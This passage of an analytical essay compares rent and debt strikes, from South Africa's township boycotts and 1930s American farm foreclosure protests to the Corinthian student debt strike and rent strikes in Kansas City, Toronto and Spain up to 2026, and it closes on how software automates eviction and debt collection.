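Many councils had stopped working before most of the rent boycotts began. By June 1985, 240 councillors and officials had resigned, including 27 mayors. In January 1986, when the boycotts were still largely confined to the Vaal and the northern Orange Free State, Bennett and colleagues found only about five of the 38 new town councils working properly. They attributed this to attacks on councillors, some 75 of whom had suffered violence against themselves or their homes. The councils had also been short of money from the start. Work In Progress blamed the boycotts for the collapse of 35 councils by September 1986, but the boycotts probably did more to stop the government from rebuilding the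 councils than to bring them down.

The government tried to rebuild the township councils. It set up regional bodies to tax payrolls and business turnover, partly so that the councils would depend less on rents. It also gave failing councils grants, which Polity dismisses as "too little too late". A council with enough money can survive without rent, but it also needs people to stand for office, collect the rubbish and move into empty houses. When the council in Mamelodi stopped removing refuse, residents' committees collected it for about two months, until police began escorting the municipal collectors. In Soweto some rent collectors wore masks. By October 1990 more than a third of the seats on Black Local Authorities were vacant, and government-appointed administrators were running many of the councils that had failed, according to *the legacy of apartheid*.

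The rent boycott alone probably would not have brought down apartheid, because the government could tolerate badly run townships for years as long as their residents kept coming to work and white towns ran normally. Other protests disrupted both. Black customers boycotted white shops, which, together with the refusal to pay rents and service charges, persuaded some white municipalities to negotiate. Strikes worried employers. Foreign banks refused to renew loans, which hurt the whole economy, and armed attacks and township violence continued. A government White Paper (Polity) calls the crisis in local government "a major force" behind the national reforms that began in 1990. This seems fair, although supporters of the government that wrote it had led the boycotts.

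Lost rent does not seem to have made the state negotiate in Soweto, since the council had already recovered much of its rent when the state made its offer in 1989. But the state still faced unpaid electricity bills and a boycott it could contain but not end, and it had no councillors whom residents would accept. Officials needed somebody who could get residents to pay, and by then that meant the boycott's leaders.

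### Nonpayment after apartheid

South Africa held its first election open to voters of all races in April 1994, but that September councils around Johannesburg faced another mass boycott of rents and service charges. The province wrote off R1.5 billion, The Independent reported. Joe Slovo, the new housing minister and a veteran of the struggle against apartheid, said tenants must start paying at once. In 1995 the government launched Masakhane, a campaign whose name means roughly "let us build together", to persuade people to pay for services now that they had elected the government. Three years later payments were improving, according to Polity, but nonpayment was still straining municipal budgets.

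Some officials and commentators blamed habit, arguing that ten years of boycotts had taught people that they need not pay. United Nations University's account takes a similar view, describing residents' "give me" demands for free houses and unlimited water at low flat rates. But it also reports that by October 1994 poor white residents, who had not spent the 1980s on rent strike, were asking for the same concessions.

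Poverty explains more of it. The region around Johannesburg and Pretoria lost about 143,000 manufacturing jobs between 1980 and 1991. When Johannesburg later offered to cancel the arrears of its poorest account holders, most of those who registered came from the Soweto area and 57% were pensioners, according to the Mail & Guardian. But the scheme was only for people in hardship, so who registered is weak evidence about residents who could have paid. Poor service gave those residents a reason not to pay. The new councils had inherited broken pipes and long backlogs, and residents had complained for years of paying for services they did not get.

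Repeated write-offs probably discouraged residents from paying. After the cancellations of 1990 and 1994, Eskom, the electricity company, wrote off another R1.39 billion in arrears around Johannesburg in 2003. A resident who paid R1,000 of arrears just before a write-off would be R1,000 worse off than a neighbour who had waited.

### Prepaid meters

Households with ordinary meters pay for water or electricity after using it. Those with prepaid meters buy credit first, and the meter shuts off the supply when the credit runs out. If 1,000 households that each use R50 of water a month refuse to pay, under ordinary metering they owe R300,000 after six months, and the utility has to send crews to cut them off, perhaps through a crowd. Under prepaid metering, each household's water stops when its credit runs out. The utility loses sales but saves the cost of supplying the water, and it has no debts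 to collect or write off.

Refusing to buy credit is closer to a consumer boycott than to a rent strike, and few people can boycott water for long. Households also run out of credit on different days, so there is no single moment when officials arrive and neighbours can gather to stop them.

*Democracy's Infrastructure*, by Antina von Schnitzler, follows the engineers, officials and residents who fought over prepaid water meters in Soweto. She argues that officials hoped the meters would "delink" payment from larger claims to citizenship (quoted in Okune 2018, *MACRO*). In the 1980s an unpaid bill had also been a protest against a government that residents had not chosen, but an empty prepaid meter showed only that somebody had not bought credit.

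Residents bypassed the meters and made illegal connections, according to the book's summary in UAM Iztapalapa's library catalogue. This could keep the water running, much as rewiring had kept Soweto's lights on in 1988. But people who bypass a meter usually want to hide it, which makes it hard to use as a bargaining threat. The utility still needs workers willing to go from house to house looking for illegal connections.

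## When have debtors forced creditors or governments to give way?

South Africa's township residents owed money to councils that struggled to collect it. Most borrowers owe money to lenders with much better means of collecting, and they have seldom joined together in refusing to pay. American farmers in the early 1930s came closest to doing this on a large scale. Many could not pay their mortgages anyway, so they worked together to stop lenders from selling their farms and animals.

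### Falling prices and fixed mortgages

American crop prices doubled between 1915 and 1919 while war disrupted European farming, and American farmers borrowed to buy more land. Most of their mortgages required only interest payments until the whole principal fell due at the end of the term, as Drall and Rawcliffe explain in *The Economic Consequences of Foreclosure Suspensions in the Great Depression* (2026). Then European farms recovered and prices collapsed. Alston (1984), in *Farm foreclosure moratorium legislation*, blames many of the foreclosures of the next two decades on mortgage payments that stayed the same in dollars while farmers' earnings fell.

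Suppose a farmer owed $300 a year in interest. At 60 cents a bushel, 500 bushels of corn would cover it. At 15 cents it would take 2,000 bushels, and a farmer who grew only 1,800 could sell the whole crop and still fall behind.

Farm foreclosures averaged 96,000 a year between 1921 and 1940 and peaked near 200,000 in 1933. Land prices had fallen, so a lender who foreclosed often ended up with a farm nobody wanted to buy.

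### Penny auctions and the attack at Le Mars

In 1932 Milo Reno, a former president of the Iowa Farmers' Union, helped found the Farmers' Holiday Association. The "holiday" was a plan to keep produce off the market until prices covered the cost of growing it. Pickets blocked roads into Sioux City, Iowa, that August, but prices did not recover. Over the winter, members and many other farmers turned to disrupting foreclosure sales.

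At a penny auction, neighbours packed the sale, bid a few cents for each cow or plough, and kept outsiders from bidding more, sometimes with threats. Then they left everything with the farmer. A bank that had lent $800 against the animals and machinery might get $5 and lose its collateral. It could still sue for the other $795, but the farmer had little left to seize because the neighbours now owned the cows.

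Land was harder to protect, because the lender could bid for the farm without spending cash. A lender owed $10,000 might buy the farm for $6,000 and then pursue the farmer for the remaining $4,000. Crowds tried to stop such sales, or to make the lender's agent bid the full amount owed, which at least wiped out the debt. In January 1933 a crowd in Le Mars, Iowa, threatened a lawyer for New York Life, a big insurance company, until he agreed to seek a higher bid. By the end of the month the company had suspended foreclosures on Iowa farms.

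On 27 April 1933, farmers in Le Mars, Iowa, seized Judge Charles Bradley in his courtroom because he would not promise to stop signing foreclosure orders. They took him out of town, put a rope around his neck and demanded the promise again. He still refused, and they let him go. The governor declared martial law in the county and sent in the National Guard.

Iowa's legislature passed a moratorium on foreclosures in February, before the attack on Bradley. The auctions and threats earlier that winter may have helped win it, but the attack came too late to have played a part.

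### Time to pay, for those who could nearly pay

Drall and Rawcliffe count 25 states that passed foreclosure moratoria between 1933 and 1935. HousingWire's *history warns against foreclosure moratoria study* cites the economist David Wheelock's count of 27, which may be higher because he also included laws that protected only homes in towns.

Wheelock (2008), in *Changing the Rules*, found that moratoria were more common in states with large farm populations and high farm foreclosure rates. Farmers in those states also had the most reason to protest, so this pattern can't show how much the protests contributed. The protests clearly alarmed officials, though. Farmers disrupted sales and marched on state capitols, and state governments threatened to use martial law against wealthy interests that would not cooperate. Legislators also had to consider farmers' votes, since one in five Americans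 worked on a farm.

In Minnesota, for example, the farmers and homeowners got more time to repay. After a foreclosure sale, a borrower normally had a year to redeem the property by paying off the debt. The state's 1933 law let a court extend that period to as late as 1 May 1935 if the borrower paid a reasonable rent in the meantime. The Blaisdells, a couple who had lost a house in Minneapolis, got an extension at $40 a month. They would pay $960 over two years and still owe the debt. Their payments went first to taxes and upkeep and then to the lender.

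Their lender argued that the law violated the Constitution's ban on states impairing contracts. In *Home Building and Loan v. Blaisdell* (1934), the US Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The majority stressed the emergency, the temporary nature of the relief and the payments the lender received while it waited. The next year the Court struck down an Arkansas law that let borrowers keep their property for years without paying taxes, interest or rent, or showing any hardship.

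State courts also helped only some debtors. An Iowa farmer, L. E. Julius, got more time because a Federal Land Bank, a government-sponsored lender, had promised him $7,500 to refinance his debt. Mary Bukowski, a Minnesota widow who had paid nothing for five years, lost her farm. A farmer who could pay but refused on principle would have had an even weaker case.

Fewer than 5% of eligible borrowers in Minnesota applied to a court. Most bargained privately with lenders who wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. The law probably helped them too, because a lender who refused a reasonable offer might have to accept a judge's terms.

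### What the moratoria cost later borrowers

Drall and Rawcliffe compared counties with many mortgaged farms to counties with few, in states with and without foreclosure moratoria. They estimate that the laws kept at least 250,000 farms in operation. The counties most exposed to foreclosure ended up with about 15% more farms, or about 300 more per county, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. The amount of farmland hardly changed, so without the moratoria, neighbours or newcomers would have merged many of these farms into larger ones.

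Borrowing costs in those counties rose by about a tenth, so a farmer who would otherwise have paid 5% interest would pay 5.5%, or an extra $25 a year on a $5,000 loan. Some farmers could not borrow at all. Wheelock reports that private lenders made significantly fewer loans in states with moratoria, according to Wilson Quarterly (2009), and concludes that the laws shifted some of the hardship from current borrowers to future ones. But banks failed no more often in those states than elsewhere, which Drall and Rawcliffe attribute to federal protection.

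The surviving farms were smaller and worth about 20% less on average. Farmers' children were also more likely to stay on the land instead of moving into manufacturing, which paid better after the Second World War. Drall and Rawcliffe treat this as a cost but accept that legislators could not have foreseen the boom. In 1933 a quarter of American workers were unemployed, so a family that lost its farm could not count on finding a factory job.

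### The million-signature pledge and the Rolling Jubilee

Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against inequality that began in New York in 2011, revived the idea of a debt strike. That November, some of its activists asked student borrowers to pledge to stop repaying their loans once a million people had signed. A million was far more than a new campaign could recruit, and only a few thousand people ever signed.

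In 2012 a successor group called Strike Debt started the Rolling Jubilee, a much easier project that collected donations, bought old debts on the market where collectors buy them, and cancelled them. In its first year it spent about $400,000 on nearly $15 million of debt, most of it medical, or about 2.7 cents per dollar of debt. At the 5.5 cents that Kluender and colleagues report for newer bills, the same money would have cancelled only about $7 million.

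These purchases put no pressure on anybody, because the hospital had usually sold the bill already and whoever owned it got the market price. Strike Debt hoped the purchases would show people how little a collector had paid for a debt before demanding the full amount.

The method could not work for most student debt, because the federal government does not sell its loans at a discount. Americans owe about $1.66 trillion in student loans, according to *Over 200,000 Debtors and Their Allies Demand Student Loan Repayment Pause* (Wilkins, 2026). Buying all of it would cost about $50 billion, even at three cents per dollar.

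In 2014 the Rolling Jubilee bought almost $4 million of private debt owed by former Everest College students, for about three cents on the dollar. But those students usually owed much more to the government, and only the government could cancel that debt.

### The Corinthian strike

Everest belonged to Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain that once had more than 100 campuses. Investigators found that Corinthian had lied to students about how many of its graduates got jobs. Bowers recalls in *I Went on Strike to Cancel My Student Debt and Won* that hundreds of former students, including her, found one another online in 2014. Organisers from the Debt Collective, which had grown out of Strike Debt, proposed that they act together. Early in 2015 fifteen of them, the "Corinthian Fifteen", announced that they would not repay their federal loans. About 100 people eventually joined the strike.

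The strikers hardly cost the government anything. In June 2022 it cancelled the loans of all 560,000 former students, which totalled $5.8 billion, or about $10,400 each. At that average, 100 strikers would have owed about $1 million between them. Bowers writes that most of the strikers were already in default and could not have paid.

The strikers also had a legal argument. Under a federal rule from the 1990s called "borrower defense to repayment", students can ask the government to cancel their loans if their college defrauded them. Borrowers had made only about five claims in twenty years, and the Department of Education had no form for them. The Debt Collective worked with lawyers to write one and put it online. Thousands of people had used it by the spring of 2015, and strikers delivered hundreds of the applications to officials in Washington. In June the department announced its own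 claims process.

The full discharge came seven years later. Bowers credits the debtors' organising, not the Biden administration, and the housing journalist Friedrich calls the result essentially a total victory for the campaign. But others were also working against Corinthian, some before the strike began.

The Senate had been investigating the company since at least 2010. Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, sued it for false advertising in 2013 and won a judgment of over $1.1 billion in 2016. By then Corinthian was bankrupt and could not pay, but her case and the department's own findings made the fraud hard to dispute. Journalists also helped. Bowers first learned of the alleged fraud from an article, and the New York Times editorial board later supported the strikers.

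Changes of president seem to have decided the timing. Barack Obama's administration cancelled some loans one application at a time. Betsy DeVos, Donald Trump's first education secretary, halted the process, and in 2019 a judge held her in contempt because her department had kept collecting from former Corinthian students. Joe Biden's administration cancelled all the loans, including those of people who had never applied, which was roughly what the strikers had asked for throughout. Harris, by then the vice president, announced the decision.

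Former students of ITT Technical Institutes, another failed for-profit chain, won a similar discharge in August 2022. But some of them had also joined the strike, so their success doesn't help separate the causes.

The strike's biggest contribution was probably the claim form, which mattered much more than withholding payment. Borrowers used it to file tens of thousands of claims under a rule that had almost never been used. Officials had to answer these claims, and borrowers could go to court if officials didn't. Lawyers might have done this without a strike, but they had not done so in the previous twenty years, and the strike brought in the publicity and the applicants.

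Borrowers without a fraud claim had no comparable law to rely on. Bowers wanted Biden to cancel all federal student loans by executive order. In August 2022 Biden announced a smaller plan to cancel up to $20,000 per borrower, but the Supreme Court struck it down in June 2023 because Congress had not authorised it.

The Debt Collective says its movement has abolished more than $100 billion of debt. The Corinthian discharge and the Rolling Jubilee come to less than $6 billion. Most of the rest is probably government cancellation, which had many other supporters.

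### Back rent at Equity Residential

In October 2025 the Debt Collective tried the same approach on a private company. Eleven former tenants of Equity Residential, which owns about 84,000 American flats, announced that they would not pay their back rent. Because they had already moved out, this was a debt strike rather than a rent strike. The company could not evict them, but they also could not hold on to their flats while refusing to pay.

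Two of the strikers, Angel Speed and Dani Long, had withheld rent for more than a year over a leaking roof, broken lifts and unexpected fees. Friedrich reports that they stopped paying after learning that the company was also receiving public rent assistance for their flat. After a series of court dates, they agreed to move out, owing more than $51,000 and with an eviction on their record. They could afford another flat, but no landlord would rent to them, and they were living in their car when the strike began.

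Even if all eleven strikers owed $51,000 each, the total would be $561,000, or less than $7 for each flat the company owns. The company's market value was $25.4 billion, and it had already gone without this money for some time.

The strikers relied instead on consumer law and bad publicity. They argued that deceptive fees and poor conditions made the debts uncollectible. An online tool wrote dispute letters to collectors, credit bureaus and regulators. A collector who receives one may have to investigate, and the cost might make a doubtful debt not worth pursuing, unless AI makes the replies very cheap. The organisers also hoped that the Federal Trade Commission or state attorneys general would sue, as the commission had already sued another large landlord.

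An Equity Residential spokesman said the company "categorically denies" the claims. It had recently agreed to return $25,000 to tenants in two Los Angeles buildings who were refusing to pay disputed utility bills. Those tenants still lived there and could withhold more money every month, whereas the former tenants could only leave an old debt unpaid. In late November 2026 the Debt Collective was still recruiting Californians who owed rent to previous landlords.

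### Student debt in late 2026

Far more Americans have stopped repaying student loans than have ever joined any rent or debt strike. About 5.3 million borrowers were in default when the government began sending them to debt collectors again in May 2025, according to Axios' *What to know about student loan debt collections* (2025). By July 2026, about 9.5 million were in default.

Few borrowers in default seem to be refusing to pay on principle. In Mississippi, Louisiana and New Mexico, which are among the poorest states, more than a quarter of borrowers are in default, according to Henderson's *Student Loan Default Collections Could Return in 2027* (2026). Some others may have been confused about whether they had to pay. Preston Cooper, an analyst at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, thinks the government did a poor job of telling people that payments had really restarted after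 the pandemic.

The rise in student loan delinquency may be slowing. In the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student loan balances were at least 90 days past due, but the rate at which balances became that late had fallen from 14.26% to 7.72% (Farrington 2026, *New York Fed*).

Defaulters won one reprieve in 2026 without a strike. The government had planned to start garnishing wages in the week of 7 January but called this off on 16 January. The U.S. Department of Education said the delay would give borrowers time to look at new repayment plans and use a second chance to rehabilitate their loans, which means getting out of default by making an agreed series of payments. Axios' *Trump administration pauses involuntary collections on defaulted student loans* (2026) notes that the reversal came as the administration was struggling with the cost of living before the midterm elections. New repayment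 plans were already on the way when officials announced the garnishment, so they can't fully explain the reversal. The approaching elections seem a likely part of the reason.

The midterms are over, and the government is getting ready to collect again. It has begun moving the whole federal student loan portfolio from the Education Department to the Treasury, according to *The Student Loan Debt Trap* (Baratta, 2026). In September the two departments opened a website where defaulters can apply to rehabilitate or consolidate their loans, replacing paper forms. Borrowers who consolidate and then agree to automatic payments can get a temporary one-point cut in their interest rate, which would save about $200 a year on a $20,000 loan. They would have to cancel those payments before joining a strike.

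Private collectors may also return soon, after more than six years away. Blake quotes a financial adviser who warns that these collectors could earn more from borrowers who stay in default and keep making collection payments than from borrowers who get out of default. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and could investigate the contracts or pass new protections, but Trump could veto any bill.

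The largest recent campaign was a Student Debt Crisis Center petition calling on Trump to pause all federal student loan payments and interest. Wilkins reports that 209,359 people had signed it by 12 November. Signers did not commit to withholding payments, and some were supporters without loans.

The Debt Collective also campaigns for a pause, and still invites borrowers to join its "Can't Pay! Won't Pay!" student debt strike. The strike's size is hard to tell because strikers and ordinary defaulters look the same in the government's figures. Defaulters have already taken on most of the risk of striking, and if one in nine joined publicly, the strike would pass the million that Occupy's activists wanted in 2011.

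### Lenders who needed the payments and a government that did not

An insurer with a $10,000 farm mortgage at 5% lost $500 in interest each year the farmer did not pay. It could normally limit the loss by selling the farm, perhaps for $6,000. Penny auctions and threats took away that option, and low prices made it a poor one anyway. The insurer therefore had good reason to wait and accept whatever the farmer could pay.

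The $5.8 billion of Corinthian loans came to about 0.1% of federal spending in 2022, so a hundred strikers could not have forced the government to settle by withholding money.

Yet the government conceded more than private lenders had. It cancelled the debts of Corinthian's former students outright, whereas private lenders in the 1930s mostly gave farmers more time, because cancelling the principal would have meant giving up much of what they owned. Government-sponsored lenders were also more lenient in the 1930s. Drall and Rawcliffe note that the federal land banks emphasised refinancing while other lenders were foreclosing, and that states with more federal lending were less likely to pass a moratorium.

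A lender that does not need the money is hard to force, but it can afford to cancel debts if something else persuades it. A mixture of law, embarrassment and elections persuaded the US government. A rich private owner living on AI income could afford to cancel debts just as easily, but voters could not remove that owner for refusing.

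## What have rent strikes achieved since the COVID-19 pandemic began?

More than 20 million Americans lost their jobs in April 2020, and many of them could not pay the rent due on 1 May. Tenant groups asked them, and neighbours who could still pay, to withhold rent together until governments cancelled it for the duration of the emergency. Governments mostly refused, but later paid off many tenants' arrears. Since then, tenants have won more by striking in single buildings.

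### The demand to cancel rent

A moratorium on evictions lets unpaid rent build up as debt, whereas cancelling rent means tenants never owe it. Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman from Minnesota, introduced a bill in April 2020 to cancel rent and mortgage payments during the emergency. Landlords could have claimed compensation from a federal fund if they accepted conditions for five years, including limits on rent increases. Congress never voted on the bill.

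Few tenants seem to have joined an organised strike. The New York coalition Housing Justice for All reported about 12,000 pledges to withhold rent on 1 May, in a state with more than three million rented homes. Some of those who pledged may have been unable to pay anyway.

The National Multifamily Housing Council, a landlords' trade body, tracked rent payments at about 11 million professionally managed flats. Only 69% of households had paid by 5 April 2020, compared with 82% a year earlier, which briefly looked like the start of mass nonpayment. By the end of the month about 95% had paid, compared with about 98% in April 2019. Even if strikers had accounted for the whole three-point drop, it would be far below the 11% nonpayment at which Cuffy's average building breaks even.

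The tracker made tenants look better off than they were, because it counted partial payments and left out most small landlords. Census Bureau surveys found nearly one renter in five behind on rent in early 2021. Many renters therefore could not pay in full, but very few of them had joined a rent strike.

### Why governments paid the landlords

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, banned most evictions for nonpayment. To qualify, tenants had to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they could not pay in full, had sought government help and would pay what they could. A tenant who had the money but withheld rent on principle could not truthfully sign the declaration. Tenants still owed the unpaid rent. The ban lasted, with one short gap, until the Supreme Court ended it in August 2021.

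Congress then provided about $46.6 billion in rental assistance through two laws passed in December 2020 and March 2021. Low-income tenants facing hardship could apply, and the money usually went directly to their landlords.

Landlords spend most of the rent they collect on mortgages, taxes and running costs, so cancelling rent would have left many of them short of money. Congress would have had to cancel or cover many of those payments too. Landlords could also have sued, since the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Rental assistance avoided both problems, and landlords' associations lobbied for it alongside advocates for poor tenants. Omar's bill would also have compensated landlords, but only those who accepted its conditions.

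The assistance weakened strikers' leverage over landlords. In the invented 100-flat building, a 40% strike leaves the landlord $42,000 short each month. If the government covers the rent of half the strikers, the shortfall drops to $12,000. The other half are mostly people who could have paid, and the federal eviction ban did not protect them. A landlord who expected a cheque for the full arrears also had little reason to offer anyone a lower rent.

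By the end of July 2021, however, states and cities had paid out only about $5 billion of the aid. Until the money arrived, landlords had their own reasons to press governments to help their tenants. The missed rent therefore influenced policy, but most of it was owed by tenants who had lost income, so organisers can take only part of the credit.

Students at the University of Manchester, in England, have a clearer claim to have won a concession. They withheld rent for their halls of residence and occupied an empty tower in the autumn of 2020, when most teaching had moved online. The university cut their rent by 30% for the first half of the academic year. Many of the strikers could have paid, and the university had to attract new students the following year.

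### Two strikes in Kansas City

The union KC Tenants began new rent strikes on 1 October 2024 at Quality Hill Towers in Kansas City and at Independence Towers, a few miles to the east. By the end of that month, about 36 households were on strike at Independence Towers, or 57% of the 63 occupied flats, according to KCUR's *Tenants look to expand rent strike at Kansas City apartments*. At Quality Hill Towers, about 56 households were on strike, or 24% of the 234 occupied flats.

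Quality Hill had more strikers but won much less. Its owner, Sentinel Real Estate, began filing evictions and refusing to renew leases, and the tenants paused the strike after two months, as Burns reports in *Striking Tenants Withhold Rent for 247 Days and Win*. They say they won new water heaters and boilers, but they did not win a contract.

A 24% strike would make the average American building lose money, but Sentinel could draw on income from its many other buildings. Missouri law also made it simple to remove strikers by not renewing their leases. A tenant sued for unpaid rent can argue that the flat was unfit to live in, but that defence doesn't help once the lease has expired. If the 56 strikers had one-year leases ending evenly through the year, Sentinel could have declined to renew four or five leases every month. Kansas City bans retaliation against union members, but a lawyer advising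 the tenants told KCUR that courts had not widely enforced the ban.

The owner of Independence Towers was in much worse financial shape. Fannie Mae, which backed the mortgage, sued the owner in February 2024 over the unpaid loan and the state of the building. In May a judge appointed a company called Trigild as receiver, a temporary manager who answers to the court. That July a three-year-old boy died after falling from an eighth-floor window with a damaged screen.

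Trigild had planned to start evicting nonpaying tenants that autumn, but according to Burns the strikers never faced eviction. Evicting them would have emptied more than half the building, making it harder to run and perhaps harder to sell. The judge refused to let the tenants join the court case, so they emailed him their own reports on living conditions, laid out like the receiver's. An organiser says some repairs started soon after their photographs arrived.

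A new owner bought the building for $2.8 million in April 2025 and agreed to meet the union about a month later. The two sides settled most of the terms in two hours. KCUR's *Independence Towers tenants end 8-month-long rent strike* (2025) gives the new monthly rents, from $730 for a studio to $965 for two bedrooms, about what most tenants had paid before. Tenants could renew for a second year with an increase of at most 5%. The owner also recognised the union, accepted deadlines for repairs and took $75 a month off the rent until the heating and cooling worked.

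The strikers did not have to repay the rent they withheld, which KC Tenants puts at $289,000. That is a tenth of the building's sale price, but the new owner probably lost much less, because most of the strike took place before the sale. A buyer could also see the strike and the broken pipes before making an offer, so the previous owner and its lender may have borne much of the cost of the tenants' victory through a lower price.

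### Why the tenants went after Fannie Mae

The rent cap the strikers wanted from Fannie Mae's regulator would have limited increases to 3% a year in federally backed buildings nationwide. Their state offered them almost no protection, and a concession from a landlord would help only one building. Tara Raghuveer, director of KC Tenants, argued that the public is entitled to attach conditions to federal backing because it gets landlords cheaper loans than the private market would.

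Fannie Mae was a sensible target for tenants seeking repairs because its mortgages require owners to maintain their buildings, and it can go to court if they do not. In the first month of the strike, it gave Trigild $1.35 million for work at Independence Towers, nearly half of what the building later sold for. Fannie Mae had intervened before the strike began, but the strike may well have sped up the payment.

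The rent cap was much harder to win. Ted Tozer of the Urban Institute, a think tank, told KCUR that landlords' costs typically rise by more than 3% a year and that a cap would need an act of Congress. Mark Willis, of New York University, expected landlords to borrow elsewhere. Suppose cheaper federal backing saves the invented building $60,000 a year in interest, and market rents rise by 4% a year. The cap would cost the landlord $18,000 in the first year but about $80,000 by the fourth, so refinancing with a private lender would soon look attractive. Willis's objection is strong unless the cap also covers private loans.

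The strikers also could not threaten Fannie Mae's finances as Co-op City's residents had threatened their lender's. In 2023 Fannie Mae's regulator allowed it and its sister company, Freddie Mac, to finance up to $150 billion of loans to landlords, more than 50,000 times the price of Independence Towers. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 ended most of the tenants' hopes of federal action.

### Raytown and Toronto

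KC Tenants' next victory was at Bowen Tower in Raytown, another Kansas City suburb, where nearly 30 residents withheld $110,000 between October 2025 and January 2026. The owner agreed to lower rents by up to $150 a month, make repairs and drop all evictions. Tenants would repay 35% of any withheld rent that a court had not already dealt with. An organiser told Ledonne that this came to about $25,000 (*Kansas City tenants union ends 4-month rent strike*).

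If $25,000 is 35% of the rent the deal covered, that rent totalled about $71,000 and the deal cancelled $46,000 of it. The courts had presumably settled the other $39,000. The landlord resumed negotiations after judges threw out some of the eviction cases and cancelled rent in others, according to Axios' *Raytown renters win deal as tenant unions strengthen*. The legal process seems to have helped a lot at Bowen Tower, whereas Independence Towers' organisers said that organising, not the legal process, had won their contract.

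Ontario let landlords of rent-controlled buildings raise rents by 2.5% in 2025, but they can apply to a tribunal for a larger increase to pay for renovations. MetCap Living, which manages 75 Spencer Avenue in Toronto, applied for an increase that tenants say would have come to 5.4%. Tenants of more than 30 flats stopped paying rent in March 2026. They ended the strike in September, saying the landlord had withdrawn the application, according to The Canadian Press' *Tenants in one Toronto building declare rent strike victory* (2026).

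On a $1,500 flat, the disputed part of the increase would be $43.50 a month. Thirty such households would have withheld $45,000 a month to avoid a combined increase of $1,305 a month. The landlord wanted the increase from other tenants too, but even then it would have taken a long time to make up for six months of missing rent. Dropping an application was also easier than cutting a rent that tenants were already paying.

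Another Toronto strike began on 1 September on Eglinton Avenue East, where about a dozen families stopped paying rent in protest at increases that could total 8.2% over two years. One family said eviction notices arrived within days. The building's manager said that only 10 of the 118 flats owed rent and that it did not see an organised movement.

| Building | On strike | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
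| Independence Towers | About 36 flats, 57% of those occupied | 8 months | Contract, no back rent |
| Quality Hill Towers | About 56 flats, 24% of those occupied | 2 months | Paused amid evictions, some new equipment |
| Bowen Tower | Nearly 30 residents | 4 months | Lower rents, 35% of most withheld rent repaid |
| 75 Spencer Avenue | Over 30 flats | About 6 months | Extra increase withdrawn, tenants say |
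| Eglinton Avenue East | About a dozen families | Began September 2026 | Early eviction notices |

Rent strikes probably succeed less often than three wins out of five suggests, because organisers announce victories, while a strike that falls apart may never make the news. Burns, for example, gives Quality Hill only a few sentences in an article about the success at Independence Towers. Most of the figures also come from the unions, because nearly all the owners and managers declined to comment or did not reply.

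### Beyond a single building

The wins were worthwhile, and a lasting rent cut also lowers a building's resale value. But the three successful strikes involved roughly 100 households, and the United States has almost 50 million rental homes. Each owner also had a weakness, such as a failed loan, bad results in court or an application that needed approval. Other landlords could avoid those weaknesses and keep operating as before. So far, these strikes have given tenants some power over a few owners but very little over owners as a class.

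Tenant unions are trying to organise more tenants of the same owner, which would make it harder for the owner to cover losses in one building with profits from another. The Tenant Union Federation, for example, represents more than 1,000 renters in five states whose landlord is Capital Realty Group.

In Barcelona, four residents of the Bloc Papallona building began a rent strike on 15 October 2026 against New Amsterdam Developers, a Dutch investment fund. They want to create "an economic problem" that forces the fund to sell well below market value, and to press the city to take over the building, according to Catalan News' *Barcelona tenants launch rent strike against investment fund* (2026). Four unpaid rents are unlikely to cause the fund much trouble, but the residents hope to spread the strike to its other buildings. Their union says two years of campaigning had already prevented evictions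 there.

Their strike began during a much larger protest movement. Average rents in Spain had almost doubled in ten years. That autumn, television viewers saw the eviction of an 87-year-old Madrid woman known as Maricarmen, who died soon afterwards. Parliament rejected the government's emergency housing measures, and the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called an early election. Housing activists called a general strike for 11 November, and Spain's two biggest trade unions backed it, according to ABC News' *Spain's first general strike in 14 years* (2026).

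The organisers' website, Huelga General por la Vivienda, described the strike as more than a labour strike or a tenants' strike. In practice people mainly stopped work, so their employers lost output while landlords could still collect the November rent. The strike resembled the Glasgow shipyard workers' march in 1915 more than the rent strike that led up to that march.

Organisers of Spain's general strike over housing costs claimed turnout of between 41% and 75%, depending on the region (El Plural, *Los sindicatos cifran entre el 41% y el 75% el seguimiento*, 2026), while employers put it below 5% (RTVE, *Decenas de miles de personas ignoran la lluvia*, 2026). Electricity use suggested that the strike was smaller than either of the two general strikes in 2012 (Euronews, *La huelga general del 11N en España, en cifras*, 2026). Both sides agreed that support was stronger in heavy industry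 and transport than in shops and restaurants (Associated Press, *Spain’s workers hold a general strike over housing costs*, 2026). Officials counted 120,000 marchers in Madrid and 55,000 in Barcelona (Rodríguez Ayala, *La huelga general por la vivienda moviliza a miles de personas*, 2026).

The next day, the small interim parliament that sits before an election passed a housing decree by 35 votes to 34. The decree protects vulnerable tenants from eviction until 2030 if the authorities cannot rehouse them, lets tenants extend leases by up to two years, and limits rent increases until the end of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Spanish parliament passes housing measures after nationwide strike, protests* (2026). Members rejected a second decree that would have let tenants extend their leases indefinitely.

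The margin was one vote, so the strike could have made the difference. But Wilson (2026) explains in *Spain approves housing measures after huge protests* that the government had also waited for a chamber where it had slightly better numbers, and had moved the least popular measure into the second decree. Those tactics might have been enough without a strike. The earlier protests over Maricarmen probably mattered more, because they had led the government to propose the measures.

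The conservative People's Party promised to repeal the decree if it won. On 29 November it and the far-right Vox party took 185 of the 350 seats, according to preliminary results in Xinhua's *Spain's right-wing parties secure majority of lower house seats* (2026). Housing was not the only issue in the campaign, as a train crash that killed 69 people dominated the news for part of it. But the two parties now have the votes to undo the decree's gains for all of Spain's tenants, whereas the tenants of Independence Towers still have a union that can strike again.

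## Do automated screening, eviction filing and debt collection weaken refusal?

To break a rent strike through the courts, a landlord has to notice who hasn't paid, sue each household, win, and get an officer to remove the tenants. A private lender goes through much the same steps but ends by taking wages or savings. Software has made the early steps much cheaper. It has hardly changed physical eviction, but it can make a lawsuit harm even tenants who keep their homes.

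| Step | What software can do in 2026 | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a missed payment | Flag it at once and send reminders | Usually nothing |
| Chasing the money | Phone people, answer questions, record promises | Unusual disputes |
| Filing a case | Gather the facts and draft the papers | Somebody answerable for the claim |
| Winning judgment | Check whether the papers are complete | A judge, or a clerk with authority to decide |
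| Taking the home or the money | Prepare orders, deduct from pay | An officer at the door, or an employer who complies |
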